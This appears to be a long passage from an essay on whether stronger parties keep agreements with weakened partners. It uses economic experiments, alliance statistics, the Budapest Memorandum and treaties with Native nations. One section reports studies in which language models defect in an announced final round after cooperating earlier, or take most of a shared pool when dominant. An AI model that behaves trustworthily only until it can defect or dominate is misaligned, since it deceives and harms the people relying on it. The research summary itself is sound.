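An earlier participant advised the other 38 to give support if everyone before them had done so and otherwise to refuse. Support rose to 11 of 30 choices, or 37 per cent, though the difference was only marginally significant. Twenty students now wrote plans that depended on past conduct, while sixteen still planned to refuse regardless. The later journal version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), reports the more pessimistic finding that most subjects ignored past conduct even after the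 advice.

Offerman and colleagues then had a computer put the written plans in random order a million times. Among plans written with the advice, support started at 37 per cent and fell to 7 per cent further down the line, while support among plans written without it held steady at 18 per cent. A single refusal made everyone who followed the advice refuse from then on. Only one student in each group avoided this, with a rule that punished refusers but spared anyone who had refused only in order to punish. The worker who would not feed the miser faced the same problem.

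*Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995) tested monitoring more directly, by changing what later generations could learn about earlier ones. It found that voluntary support was fairly high, even among experienced players, and hardly depended on whether anyone could check. There were only weak signs that players rewarded past generosity. Players must have had some reason to give other than fear of the next generation's judgement, perhaps that giving made the whole group better off. Offerman and colleagues caution that in a similar experiment by van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment* (1998), the line of generations was finite, so selfish players had no reason to give, and the same people played repeatedly, which could have encouraged giving for other reasons.

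In *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings* (1997), van der Heijden and the same co-authors let players save for their own old age, and the players gradually stopped taking part in transfers between generations. A stronger party that can secure its own future may likewise lose interest in an arrangement that protects the weak.

Replacing group members one at a time seems to help sustain cooperation. Duffy and Lafky (2015), in *Birth, death and public good provision*, used a game in which group members decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits them all. Contributions usually shrink as such a game goes on, but they shrank significantly less when new members regularly replaced old ones than when a fixed group faced a shared end date. This fits the idea that cooperation lasts better when a group has no shared final round, although students in a single session have far less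 time to learn cooperative habits than people who grow up among their elders.

### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to run similar games with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by describing the rules in text and recording the model's choices. They have published little on the case most relevant here, where two models make an agreement and one then loses its power. Most existing experiments study either unequal power or a known ending, but not both.

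*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tests how unequal power affects four copies of a model drawing on a shared pool. When all four had equal power, they divided the proceeds almost equally. Adding a dominant agent reduced equality by an average of 20.5 per cent in the version where it did most damage, but models differed widely. In that version, a dominant GPT-4o-mini took 95.5 per cent of what remained in the pool and a dominant Llama-3.3-70B took 87.4 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 took only 20.5 per cent. The rules gave all of them the chance to take more, so power alone can't explain the differences. However, these are older models, and the experiment compares groups with and without a dominant member rather than testing what happens when a partner loses power halfway through.

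The largest test of known endings is in Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which had 25 models play each other and a set of fixed strategies. In the ten-round games, the prompt gave the number of rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57 per cent of the time in the last, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent typical of people in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro began at 87 per cent and stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, but never cooperated in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.

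Gemini 3 Pro would have looked trustworthy to any partner who saw only the first nine rounds. Claude's record is harder to interpret. Its written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round, but Affonso could not rule out that the model had not reasoned backward from the end of the game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a weaker model with 32 billion parameters kept contributing in an announced last round under all but one of the settings tested, apparently because it did not reason backward. A partner that keeps its word for this reason might stop once it became more capable.

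Affonso also paired models of very different ability, a gap that experiments on students rarely include. But both players had the same two moves and the same payoffs, so a much abler model could not take what the other held or invent a move outside the rules. A model's measured disposition also does not reliably carry over to its next version. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

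## Statistics on broken alliances and the survival of small states

Outsiders can check whether governments keep a military alliance by comparing what they do in a war with what the treaty requires. Political scientists have listed the alliances signed since 1815 and recorded whether governments kept the ones that applied when a war broke out.

### How often allies keep their promises

*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for Norway's defence research institute, reports that the first counts, two studies published in 1980, found that allies honoured their commitments in only 27 and 23 per cent of cases. Those studies asked whether a state joined its ally's war, which many treaties did not require. Some treaties oblige a government only to consult its partner, stay neutral or refrain from attacking it. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000)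 compared what each government did with what it had specifically promised, and found that 74.5 per cent of alliances were honoured in the period from 1816 to 1945.

Under their rules, a war counts only if it triggers the treaty's terms. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, obliged the United States to defend members only against communist aggression, so Pakistan's 1971 war with India did not trigger that promise, although Pakistan was a member. When a war does trigger the terms, a government that promised to fight honours the treaty if it fights beside its ally and violates it if it stays out.

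Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, extended this approach to 2003 and found that governments honoured 50 per cent of all commitments and 41 per cent of defence pacts. The figures that Storm reports imply that allies honoured defence pacts in about 61 per cent of the 59 tests before 1945, but in only 14 per cent of the 43 tests afterwards.

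The scoring may explain part of this fall. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a state as having fought only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle, so providing weapons, bases or naval escorts did not count. By this standard, the United States has not honoured a single alliance since 1945. Storm traces that record to five cases. In one, the 1958 crisis over islands held by Taiwan, American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys, but the United States did not enter a war. Two more come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries and could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

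Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) provide the newest count in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* They estimate that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years. They too find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but the low figure for those alliances comes from a few closely related cases. Two-thirds is probably the best single estimate, and there is too little independent evidence for the postwar decline to give it much weight.

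### When an ally's power changes

These averages do not show whether weakened partners fare worse than others. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) came closer by examining how broken promises differed from kept ones. Leeds reasoned that governments seldom go to the trouble of making an alliance they expect to break, so when they break one, something has usually changed since they signed. Her data on 1816 to 1944 supported this, as violations were more likely when a member's power or policymaking process had changed since the signing. Major powers and undemocratic states were also more likely to break their promises, which Leeds attributed to the milder consequences they faced.

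Gains and losses of power both predicted violations. This fits the prediction that a deal is less likely to hold as the power behind it declines, but it does not show who abandoned whom. The same correlation would appear whether strong states deserted partners that had become useless or weakened states broke their own promises because they could no longer fight.

In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) studied how alliances end in peacetime as well as in war. Of 304 alliances between two states signed between 1816 and 1989, 34 per cent ended in a violation. In 25 per cent, the members replaced the treaty with a new one, in 16 per cent the treaty had served its purpose, and in 11 per cent an outside power conquered a member. An alliance was more likely to end early if a member's power had changed greatly since the signing. Leeds and Savun had expected this whether the member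 had grown weaker or stronger, since a weaker ally has less to contribute and a stronger one needs less help.

The renegotiated alliances are treated as ended by mutual agreement, but some of that 25 per cent may have been forced renegotiations, like the king's new lease at 100 marks.

### Which promises get tested

A government planning an attack will prefer a victim whose allies seem unlikely to fight. Suppose that in 80 of 100 alliances the allies would certainly fight, and in the other 20 they would fight half the time. If all 100 alliances were tested, allies would keep about 90 promises. But if attackers challenge only 4 of the firm alliances and 10 of the doubtful ones, historians will observe 14 tests and about 9 kept promises, or 64 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how historians could find that allies kept about two-thirds of their promises even if allies would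 have kept far more had every alliance been tested.

Evidence suggests that attackers do choose in this way. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* reports that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets. Similarly, Nieman and Gibler say democracies appear to be better allies only because they tend to live in peaceful surroundings, where their promises are rarely tested. Storm estimates that wars tested 53 per cent of the defence pacts in force before 1945, but only 19 per cent of those in force between 1945 and 2003. NATO's members have invoked their mutual-defence clause once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the counts exclude this case because the attackers were not a state.

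Another bias works in the opposite direction. Disputes involving unreliable alliances are also the least likely to escalate to war, perhaps because a state that expects no help gives in. France had a treaty to defend Czechoslovakia, but agreed at Munich in 1938 to give part of it to Germany. Germany got the territory without a war, so a count limited to wars leaves out one of the best-known betrayals of a small ally. The true share of kept promises could therefore be higher or lower than two-thirds.

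### How states disappear

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, or about 43 in all, although the world then had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

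Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival. Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, even after she accounted for power and alliances. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and because of the commitment problem, neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A king might therefore annex a harmless neighbour he would otherwise have ignored. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after fighting China and Russia. In the harbour example, the republic might have more to fear from a second kingdom across the strait than from losing its own ships.

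Trade agreements gave little protection. Fazal reports that African and Asian states with commercial treaties with powers such as Britain and France were more likely to die than states in Latin America and the Middle East where the same powers kept embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab in India but, by her account, never established diplomatic missions there, and it later annexed all three. Fazal thinks diplomatic recognition showed which states the powers considered open to conquest. But Britain may have sent no diplomats to Punjab because it already saw the state that way, so an embassy might not have saved it.

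### Why conquest became rare

After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal attributes the decline mostly to a norm against taking another state's territory by force, which the victors of the Second World War wrote into the United Nations Charter. Others point to nuclear weapons, which made war between great powers far more dangerous, or to trade, which lets a country obtain resources without conquest. American power may also explain the decline, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the norm. Fazal's *State Death* argues that the United States imposed the norm and that violent state death could return if American power or preferences shifted.

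All of these developments came within a few decades of each other, so a graph of conquests cannot show which one explains the decline. The form invasions took is more informative. The Soviet Union installed a friendly government in Hungary in 1956 and claimed no Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, though it claimed some disputed islands. A norm about borders explains why the invaders stopped short of annexation more readily than fear of nuclear war does, since that fear might have prevented the invasions altogether. Trade seems a weaker explanation by itself, because commercial treaties had done little to protect African and Asian states.

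Restraint between European empires in their colonies also began before 1945. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) shows that these empires took no territory from one another's colonies between 1815 and 1914. Britain nearly fought Russia over Panjdeh, on the Afghan frontier, in 1885, and France over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898, but both disputes ended without war. The empires restrained themselves without nuclear weapons or American supervision. They did not extend this restraint to the Africans and Asians they were conquering, whom they regarded as uncivilised and so outside the law that applied between Europeans.

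Scholars disagree about whether the modern norm against conquest is failing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, calls it "highly resilient", since most states still accept the borders that followed the Second World War. Fazal wrote in *Conquest Is Back* (2025) that it was crumbling. If Russia kept parts of Ukraine, and especially if other countries recognised the transfer, more powers might be tempted to try the same. Hathaway and Shapiro, in *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), also point to President Trump's threats to use force for territorial claims. Goettlich expects governments to change how they apply the rule rather than abandon it. Scholars disagree partly because some look at borders, which reflect what leaders have already done, and others look at threats, which may indicate what leaders will do next. The norm could lose much of its influence before many borders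 moved.

### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so it is doubtful how soon Ukraine could have used the warheads. But Ukraine could refuse to hand them over, which gave it bargaining power with Russia and the United States. On 5 December 1994, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed a memorandum in Budapest with the leaders of Russia, Britain and the United States. The last warheads left for Russia in June 1996. In return, Ukraine also received fuel for its nuclear power stations and American money to help it disarm.

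In the memorandum, the three powers reaffirmed their commitment "to respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine". They would refrain from "the threat or use of force" against its territorial integrity or political independence, and from using economic coercion to gain advantages over it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it, except in response to certain attacks. If Ukraine suffered or was threatened with aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", they would seek immediate United Nations Security Council action. All four governments would consult if anyone questioned whether a party was keeping these commitments.

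The memorandum set no penalty for a breach, named no court to judge one and did not oblige the other signatories to defend Ukraine. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment like the one NATO members have. The Ukrainian text nevertheless uses the word for guarantees.

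In February 2014, after protests drove Ukraine's president from office, Russian troops seized Crimea. Russia annexed it in March and then backed armed separatists in the east. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, but Russia's foreign minister would not meet his Ukrainian counterpart. President Putin suggested that the revolution might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions but sent no troops to fight. Fazal thinks this relatively weak Western response probably encouraged Putin. Russia invaded the rest of the country in February 2022, and that September it said it was annexing four more regions. At the end of 2025 it held about a fifth of Ukraine. That December, President Zelensky offered to give up Ukraine's bid to join NATO in return for legally binding security guarantees.

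Russia broke its promise. The United States and Britain had never promised to fight, so staying out of the war would not count as a violation under the rules Leeds and colleagues used. The weapons and money they sent after 2022 went beyond what the memorandum required. This support helped Ukraine survive, but it did not make Russia return the territory.

It is less clear that Russia attacked because Ukraine had disarmed. Russia seized Crimea eighteen years after the last warheads left Ukraine. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet warheads and received similar assurances in Budapest on the same day, and Russia has annexed neither. Belarus remained a close Russian ally, whereas many Ukrainians wanted closer ties with the European Union. Ukraine also lies between Russia and NATO, like one of Fazal's buffer states. Keeping the warheads might have deterred the invasion, but their removal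 alone cannot explain why Russia chose Ukraine or why it waited until 2014.

### Property inside a surviving state

Ukraine has lost a fifth of its land, but it still conducts its own foreign policy, so it has survived by Fazal's definition. Its state gas company, Naftogaz, lost its assets in Crimea after Russia annexed the peninsula, and in 2023 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the company $5 billion for them. Statistics on wartime aid and state survival don't include the lost assets or the award.

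A state can also survive while its ruler plunders its people. Fazal observes that the norm against conquest helped Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, do this. Since he did not need a strong army to defend his borders, he could concentrate on extracting the country's resources for himself. Conversely, by Fazal's definition, an Indian prince who let Britain run his foreign relations lost his state, even if he kept his palaces and land.

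## Statistics and court records on treaties with Native nations in the United States and Canada

The United States made nearly 600 treaties and other agreements with Native nations between the 1780s and the early twentieth century. The first were with neighbours it could not risk fighting, but many of the last were with peoples who depended on it for food. The texts show what the government demanded as its partners lost bargaining power, but not whether it kept its word. Court records are better evidence of that, and some cover more than a century of dealings under a single treaty.

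### How the terms changed

In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling describes converting about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 into machine-readable text and using a computer to score how much of the text in each pair matched. He then looked for the single dimension along which the documents differed most. The method did not identify what this dimension represented, so he examined which words were common at each end and where well-known treaties fell. *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), which reports the results, interprets the dimension as a scale of harshness, with the agreements that took the most land and resources at one end.

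Spirling found that agreements between the United States and the tribes became harsher in the 1820s, which he attributes to the growing power of the United States relative to the tribes. One likely reason for the timing is that the tribes had just lost their other potential allies. Britain stopped supporting them after the War of 1812, and Spain handed over Florida in 1821. Spirling found little change in 1871, which historians had often treated as the turning point. In that year Congress stopped the president from making treaties with tribes, which gave the House of Representatives a say in later agreements. The lack of change in the terms suggests that it didn't matter much who negotiated for the United States.

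Some of the similarity between treaties on this scale may reflect copying, because *Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground* (Catalano, 2018) found that treaty authors frequently borrowed content and language from earlier documents. The scale also measures only what the parties wrote down, and it includes agreements that never took effect. In 1851, more than 100 nations in California signed 18 treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and reserved about 8.5 million for themselves. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without payment. One of California's senators explained that the reservations contained mineral land and that the whole army could not have kept miners out.

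Settlers were a large part of the growing pressure. Their numbers rose from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Economic historians have matched land cessions to settler population by county from 1790 to 1871. Even a sparse settler population in a neighbouring county made a nation more likely to give up its land in a given decade, after allowing for the number of settlers in the county itself. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the price it paid for land. If Native nations' property rights had been secure, the settlers might have strengthened those nations' position by making their land more valuable.

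In 1820 the smallest plot the government sold cost $100 in cash, about 100 days' wages for a farm worker in Massachusetts, so many settlers occupied land without waiting for a sale. A law of 1807 allowed the army to remove them, but the government rarely used it. As squatters gained votes, Congress began to reward them, and from 1841 a squatter could buy 160 acres at the minimum price before anyone else could bid. When Congress chartered a railway to the Pacific in 1862, it also promised to end Indian title along the route as quickly as possible. The line was finished in 1869, before the nations had ceded all of the land beneath it.

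Nations lost less where fewer settlers wanted their land. When the U.S. government urged Native communities in Michigan to move west in the late 1830s, only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. In 1850 about 6,000 still lived there, some of them on land they had bought with savings from treaty payments. They had no obvious military advantage over the southern nations that the army expelled, but Michigan's soil and climate attracted fewer farmers. Elsewhere, some areas changed hands in as many as five separate transactions. Not all of these were forced renegotiations, but the United States often reopened agreements to reduce the land a nation had kept.

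### Treaties, battles and the standing army

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why Native nations and settlers increasingly fought when both would usually have been better off reaching an agreement. Their answer depends on who paid for the fighting. Suppose settlers want a valley worth 50 to them. They can buy it for 30 or spend 80 on a war to seize it. If they must pay for the war themselves, they buy. If taxpayers elsewhere pay for the army, seizing the valley costs the settlers nothing, so they lobby for war even though the country as a whole loses. Thomas Jefferson expressed a similar worry in 1792, writing that a war for the sake of a few intruders would cost other citizens, in taxes, a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

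According to *The War-Treaty Ratio*, from Reason magazine, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Settlers then usually had to fight for themselves or rely on local militias. The Mexican War of the 1840s produced a standing army, and battles outnumbered treaties for the next three decades. After the Civil War, battles became far more common and treaties stopped. Army officers had their own reasons to fight, because battles brought promotion and a large "Indian problem" justified a large army.

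The dates fit this explanation only partly. The International Center for Law & Economics's summary of the same article says that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, which would put the change well before the Mexican War. On Spirling's scale, treaty terms began to worsen even earlier. An army created in the 1840s may have made wars more frequent, but it cannot explain why the United States was already imposing harsher terms.

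Migration could have caused both the battles and the growth of the army. The National Park Service says that travellers on the western trails crossed the supposedly permanent Indian frontier in the 1840s and demanded protection, which led the army to build forts along their routes. The wars also helped to create the army. Ablavsky (2014) shows that many supporters of the U.S. Constitution used fear of Indians to argue for a standing army, and that Georgia ratified it to get federal help in a war with the Creeks. The count of treaties is also misleading after 1871, when it drops to zero because Congress barred new treaties with tribes, although officials kept making agreements with them under other names.

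Still, the argument about cost adds to the harbour example, in which the king paid for his own war and kept what he won. When one group takes the land and another pays for the soldiers, a stronger party may break an agreement even if the country as a whole would be better off keeping it.

### The Cherokee treaties

In 1791 the United States guaranteed the Cherokee all their unceded land in the Southeast. At the time, Cherokee warriors were raiding frontier settlements and could get arms from Spain, while the federal government had little money and a tiny army. Cherokee soldiers later fought on the American side against a faction of the Creeks in 1813 and 1814. By the early 1820s the United States no longer faced a rival empire in the region or needed Cherokee help in a war. The Cherokee were farming successfully and would soon have a written constitution, but they had lost most of their bargaining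 power.

Meanwhile, the temptation to take Cherokee land grew. Cotton planters wanted it, and prospectors found gold there around 1829. In 1802 the government had also made Georgia a conflicting promise to obtain the Indian land in the state for it as soon as this could be done peacefully and on reasonable terms. Unlike the Cherokee, Georgia had votes in Congress. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which provided money to move eastern tribes across the Mississippi.

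Georgia declared that its laws applied in Cherokee country. The Cherokee sued, but in 1831 the Supreme Court called them a "domestic dependent nation" and ruled that it could not hear their case because they were not a foreign state. The next year it heard a case brought by Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia refused to comply, and Worcester stayed in prison until he accepted a pardon in 1833. President Andrew Jackson, who supported removal, did nothing to protect the Cherokee from the state despite the ruling.

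In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, giving up all the nation's land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The elected Cherokee government had not authorised them, and most of the nation opposed the treaty. The Senate nevertheless approved it by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the Cherokee who had stayed, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 died in the camps or on the journey. The United States could point to a signed treaty, as the king in the harbour example could point to a new lease, but the king's lease was signed by the republic's own government.

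Debates about AI now cite removal as a precedent, and one question is whether breaking faith with the Cherokee made it harder for the United States to secure later treaties. If it did, other nations should have refused to sign treaties after 1838 or held out for better terms, but they kept signing. American Indian magazine's *1871* puts the number of treaties ratified between 1778 and 1868 at about 368, and 59 of those came in the 1860s. The terms also count against the claim, since agreements remained harsh and military strength pushed prices down.

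Other nations may still have noticed the breach, trusted the United States less, and signed anyway because refusing was worse. Foreign merchants who disliked their treatment in Bruges could move to Aardenburg, but tribes had no other buyer for their land, because federal law since 1790 had allowed them to sell it only under a treaty with the United States. Mistrust may also have made some tribes more willing to fight, but the war with the Seminoles of Florida, which would be the obvious example, began in 1835 over their own removal, three years before soldiers rounded up the Cherokee. The record gives no sign that the United States lost any treaties because of the breach, and this kind of outside enforcement could hardly have worked when every potential enforcer was also losing power.

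### The Black Hills

The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 ended a war that the Sioux, whose western branch is the Lakota, had fought with some success to keep settlers off their land. In return for peace, the United States reserved a large part of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". The Sioux gave up claims to other territory and agreed not to oppose railways outside the reservation. The treaty also gave them a safeguard against another agreement like New Echota, because no further cession would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

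The U.S. Supreme Court later reconstructed how the agreement failed. In 1874 an army expedition of nearly 1,000 men under George Custer confirmed there was gold in the Black Hills. At first the army tried to keep prospectors out. In 1875 a government commission offered to buy the hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year, but Sioux leaders wanted at least $70 million. That November President Grant decided that soldiers should stop resisting the miners, and that his officers should keep the decision confidential as they carried it out.

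In December the government told Sioux hunters, who were on land where the treaty let them hunt, to return to the reservation by the end of January. Winter made that impossible, and the army then treated them as hostile. The Sioux and their allies defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army soon forced many of them to surrender and took their weapons and horses. In August Congress refused to pay for more food until the Sioux gave up the hills. A new commission brought an agreement that was already written and collected signatures from only 10 per cent of the adult men. Congress enacted the terms anyway in February 1877.

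Grant's secret order came seven months before the Little Bighorn, so the United States broke the treaty while the Sioux could still win battles. This counts against the idea that breach simply follows military defeat. But the Sioux had by then come to depend on government food. The treaty had obliged the government to feed them for only four years, and they still needed the food when that period ended in 1872. Congress was spending more than $1 million a year on it. Officials could also expect the buffalo to disappear and settlers to keep coming. In the harbour example, too, an expected decline endangered the lease before the republic was helpless. But gold made the hills more valuable at almost the same moment, so we cannot tell from this case whether they would have been safe without it.

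The Sioux could not sue the government over the treaty until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They filed their claim in 1923 and lost in 1942. Congress created a commission for Indian claims in 1946, and the Sioux lost there in 1954. They later won the right to reopen the case because their earlier lawyer had served them badly. In 1974 the commission found that the rations bore no relation to the value of the land. The 1942 defeat still blocked a full award, so Congress passed another law in 1978 that removed that barrier. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux in 1980, 103 years after the taking.

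The award was $17.1 million, the estimated value of the Black Hills in 1877, and interest from that year brought it to more than $100 million. The government had offered $6 million in 1875, about a third of what its own courts later judged the land to be worth. The Sioux refused the money. They regard the hills as sacred and want land returned, and many fear that taking the payment would amount to agreeing to a sale. Jace Weaver's introduction to *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the unclaimed sum at more than $2 billion. The Sioux still refuse it even though, as Teaching American History's *Are Treaties Perpetual?* observes, the Lakota reservations are among the poorest places in the United States.

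### Breaking a treaty by statute

The Supreme Court later approved, in a different case, the kind of action Congress had taken against the Sioux in 1877. An 1867 treaty had promised the Kiowa and Comanche that they would lose no more land unless three-quarters of their adult men agreed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale of most of their reservation, but the tribes objected that the commissioners had misled them and had too few valid signatures. Congress changed the terms and passed them into law in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the sale.

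In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf, deciding that Congress had full authority over tribal property and could override a treaty by passing a later law. The Court would not examine whether the tribes had really consented or whether Congress had treated them fairly, because it held that judges had to presume Congress acted "in perfect good faith". The government opened more than two million acres to settlers. The decision meant that even a clear treaty protected tribal land only as long as Congress chose not to change the law.

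In its 1980 judgment on the Black Hills, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the damage by refusing to presume that Congress had acted in good faith and requiring judges to examine the historical record. If Congress had honestly tried to give a tribe the full value of its land in another form, it had acted as the tribe's guardian and owed nothing more. Otherwise, it had taken property and had to pay. Congress can still lawfully break a treaty and expropriate a tribe's land, but it may have to pay for the land.

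Treaties also kept some force because Congress did not always repeal them. Under *Lone Wolf*, Congress can end a treaty right, but judges generally require clear evidence that it meant to. They also read ambiguous passages in the tribes' favour, a special method of interpretation that *Indian Canon Originalism* traces to 1832, the year of *Worcester*. A tribe can therefore still win in court on a promise that lawmakers ignored for a century but never repealed.

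In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Creek Nation's reservation still existed. The United States had promised the Creeks this land when it removed them from the Southeast in the 1830s. Congress later divided the land into private plots, and many outsiders bought them, but Congress never passed a law ending the reservation. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, of crimes committed there, and the Court agreed with him that only federal or tribal courts could try him. The area covers about three million acres and includes most of Tulsa. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee reservation, the land the Cherokees were given in exchange for their homeland under the Treaty of New Echota.

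The victory concerned who may prosecute crimes, so Tulsa homeowners kept their houses. In 2022 the Court also let Oklahoma prosecute non-Indians who commit crimes against Indians on reservations, which reduced the effect of the earlier decision. Congress could end these reservations by passing a law. The tribes have recovered some authority, but most of the property remains with the people who acquired it after the government broke up tribal holdings.

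### The four-dollar annuity

In one Canadian case, the stronger party kept paying but let the payment become almost worthless. In the 1840s the Crown, the legal name for the state in Canada, began licensing mines north of Lakes Huron and Superior without an agreement with the Anishinaabe, who owned the land. The Anishinaabe had fought for Britain in the War of 1812, but by the 1840s Britain had less need of military allies. They still had bargaining power because the Crown had promised in 1763 to take Indian land only by agreement, and because they could disrupt the mines. In November 1849 about 100 of them protested at a mine at Mica Bay. The governor general had their leaders arrested but also ordered his government to make a treaty.

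In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada described how William Robinson negotiated two treaties with the Anishinaabe in 1850. Shingwaukonse, a chief of the Huron Anishinaabe, asked for the usual payment for land, about $10 a year per person. Robinson had much less to spend, because the province was in financial crisis and officials thought the land would produce little. He offered a fixed sum that came to about $1.70 a year per person for the Huron Anishinaabe and $1.60 for those of Lake Superior. To make up for this, the treaties promised to increase the payments if the land produced enough for the Crown to pay more without a loss. The amount per person was not to exceed £1, or about $4, unless the monarch chose to give more.

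The chiefs had to petition for years before the government raised the annuity to $4 in 1875. The government then accepted that it should have raised it earlier, but Canada, Ontario and Quebec argued over which of them owed the arrears, and payment of these began only in 1903. The annuity has not risen since 1875. About 43,500 people were entitled to payments in 2017, so an annuity of $4 costs roughly $174,000 a year. The treaties cover more than 100,000 square kilometres, including Sudbury and its nickel mines.

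The Anishinaabe had lost their power to stop the mining long before they could get a hearing in court. From 1927 to 1951, Canadian law made it an offence to raise money for Indian claims without the government's permission. In 1982 a new constitution protected existing treaty rights, so Canada's parliament can no longer override them with an ordinary law the way *Lone Wolf* allowed Congress to. The Lake Superior nations sued in 2001 and the Huron nations in 2014.

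By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, both Canada and Ontario admitted a long breach, but they disagreed with the Anishinaabe about what the treaties required. The trial judge had decided that the Crown owed a "fair share" of its net income from the land, with no upper limit on the total. The Supreme Court thought it unlikely that a nearly bankrupt government had agreed to that in 1850. It treated $4 as a "soft cap". The Crown had to pay up to that amount when it could afford to, and it had to consider from time to time whether to pay more. It had to make that choice honourably. The Crown had not considered the matter for almost 150 years, and the Court called the Anishinaabe's treaty right "an empty shell of a treaty promise".

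The Huron nations had already settled their past claims for C$10 billion, paid half by Canada and half by Ontario. As in New Zealand's settlements with the Māori, the parties negotiated the sum rather than having a judge assess it. The Superior nations had no settlement, so the Supreme Court gave the Crown, which had broken the promise, six months to negotiate with them and, if that failed, to decide for itself how much to pay. Judges could then review both the amount and how the Crown had reached it.

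The talks failed, and the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026) records the offers. The table divides each sum by the number of beneficiaries estimated in 2017, which makes the two groups easier to compare but does not show what any individual received.

| Sum for past breaches | Total, C$ billion | C$ per beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Huron settlement | 10.0 | 334,000 |
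| Superior nations' claim at trial | 126.3 | 9.3 million |
| Superior nations' counteroffer, January 2025 | 35.7 | 2.6 million |
| Canada and Ontario's offers, December 2024 | 3.0 | 221,000 |
| Amount the Crown set, January 2025 | 3.6 | 266,000 |

In February 2026 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice left the Crown's figure of C$3.6 billion unchanged, finding that it fell "within the range of honourable results". The same judge had earlier ruled that the Anishinaabe were owed a fair share. The Superior nations received about a tenth of their counteroffer and less per person than the Huron nations, though the payment was still far more than an annuity of $4. In *Justice Hennessy’s Recent Court Decision February 27, 2026*, Jacobs (2026), one of their chiefs, told his members that their community's 7.38 per cent share was secure. That share would be about C$266 million before interest.

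Even a large award leaves disputes over who should receive it. A judge cut the fee for the Huron nations' lawyers from C$255 million to C$40 million, and Singh (2026) reports in *Legal team appeals ruling slashing $255M contingency fee to $40M* that they have appealed. Some descendants of people covered by the Huron treaty no longer appear on the membership list of any of its 21 First Nations. St.Pierre (2026) describes a separate fund for some of them in *Robinson Huron Treaty fund set for one percent*. The settlement covers only the past, so the parties must still decide how the annuity will grow.

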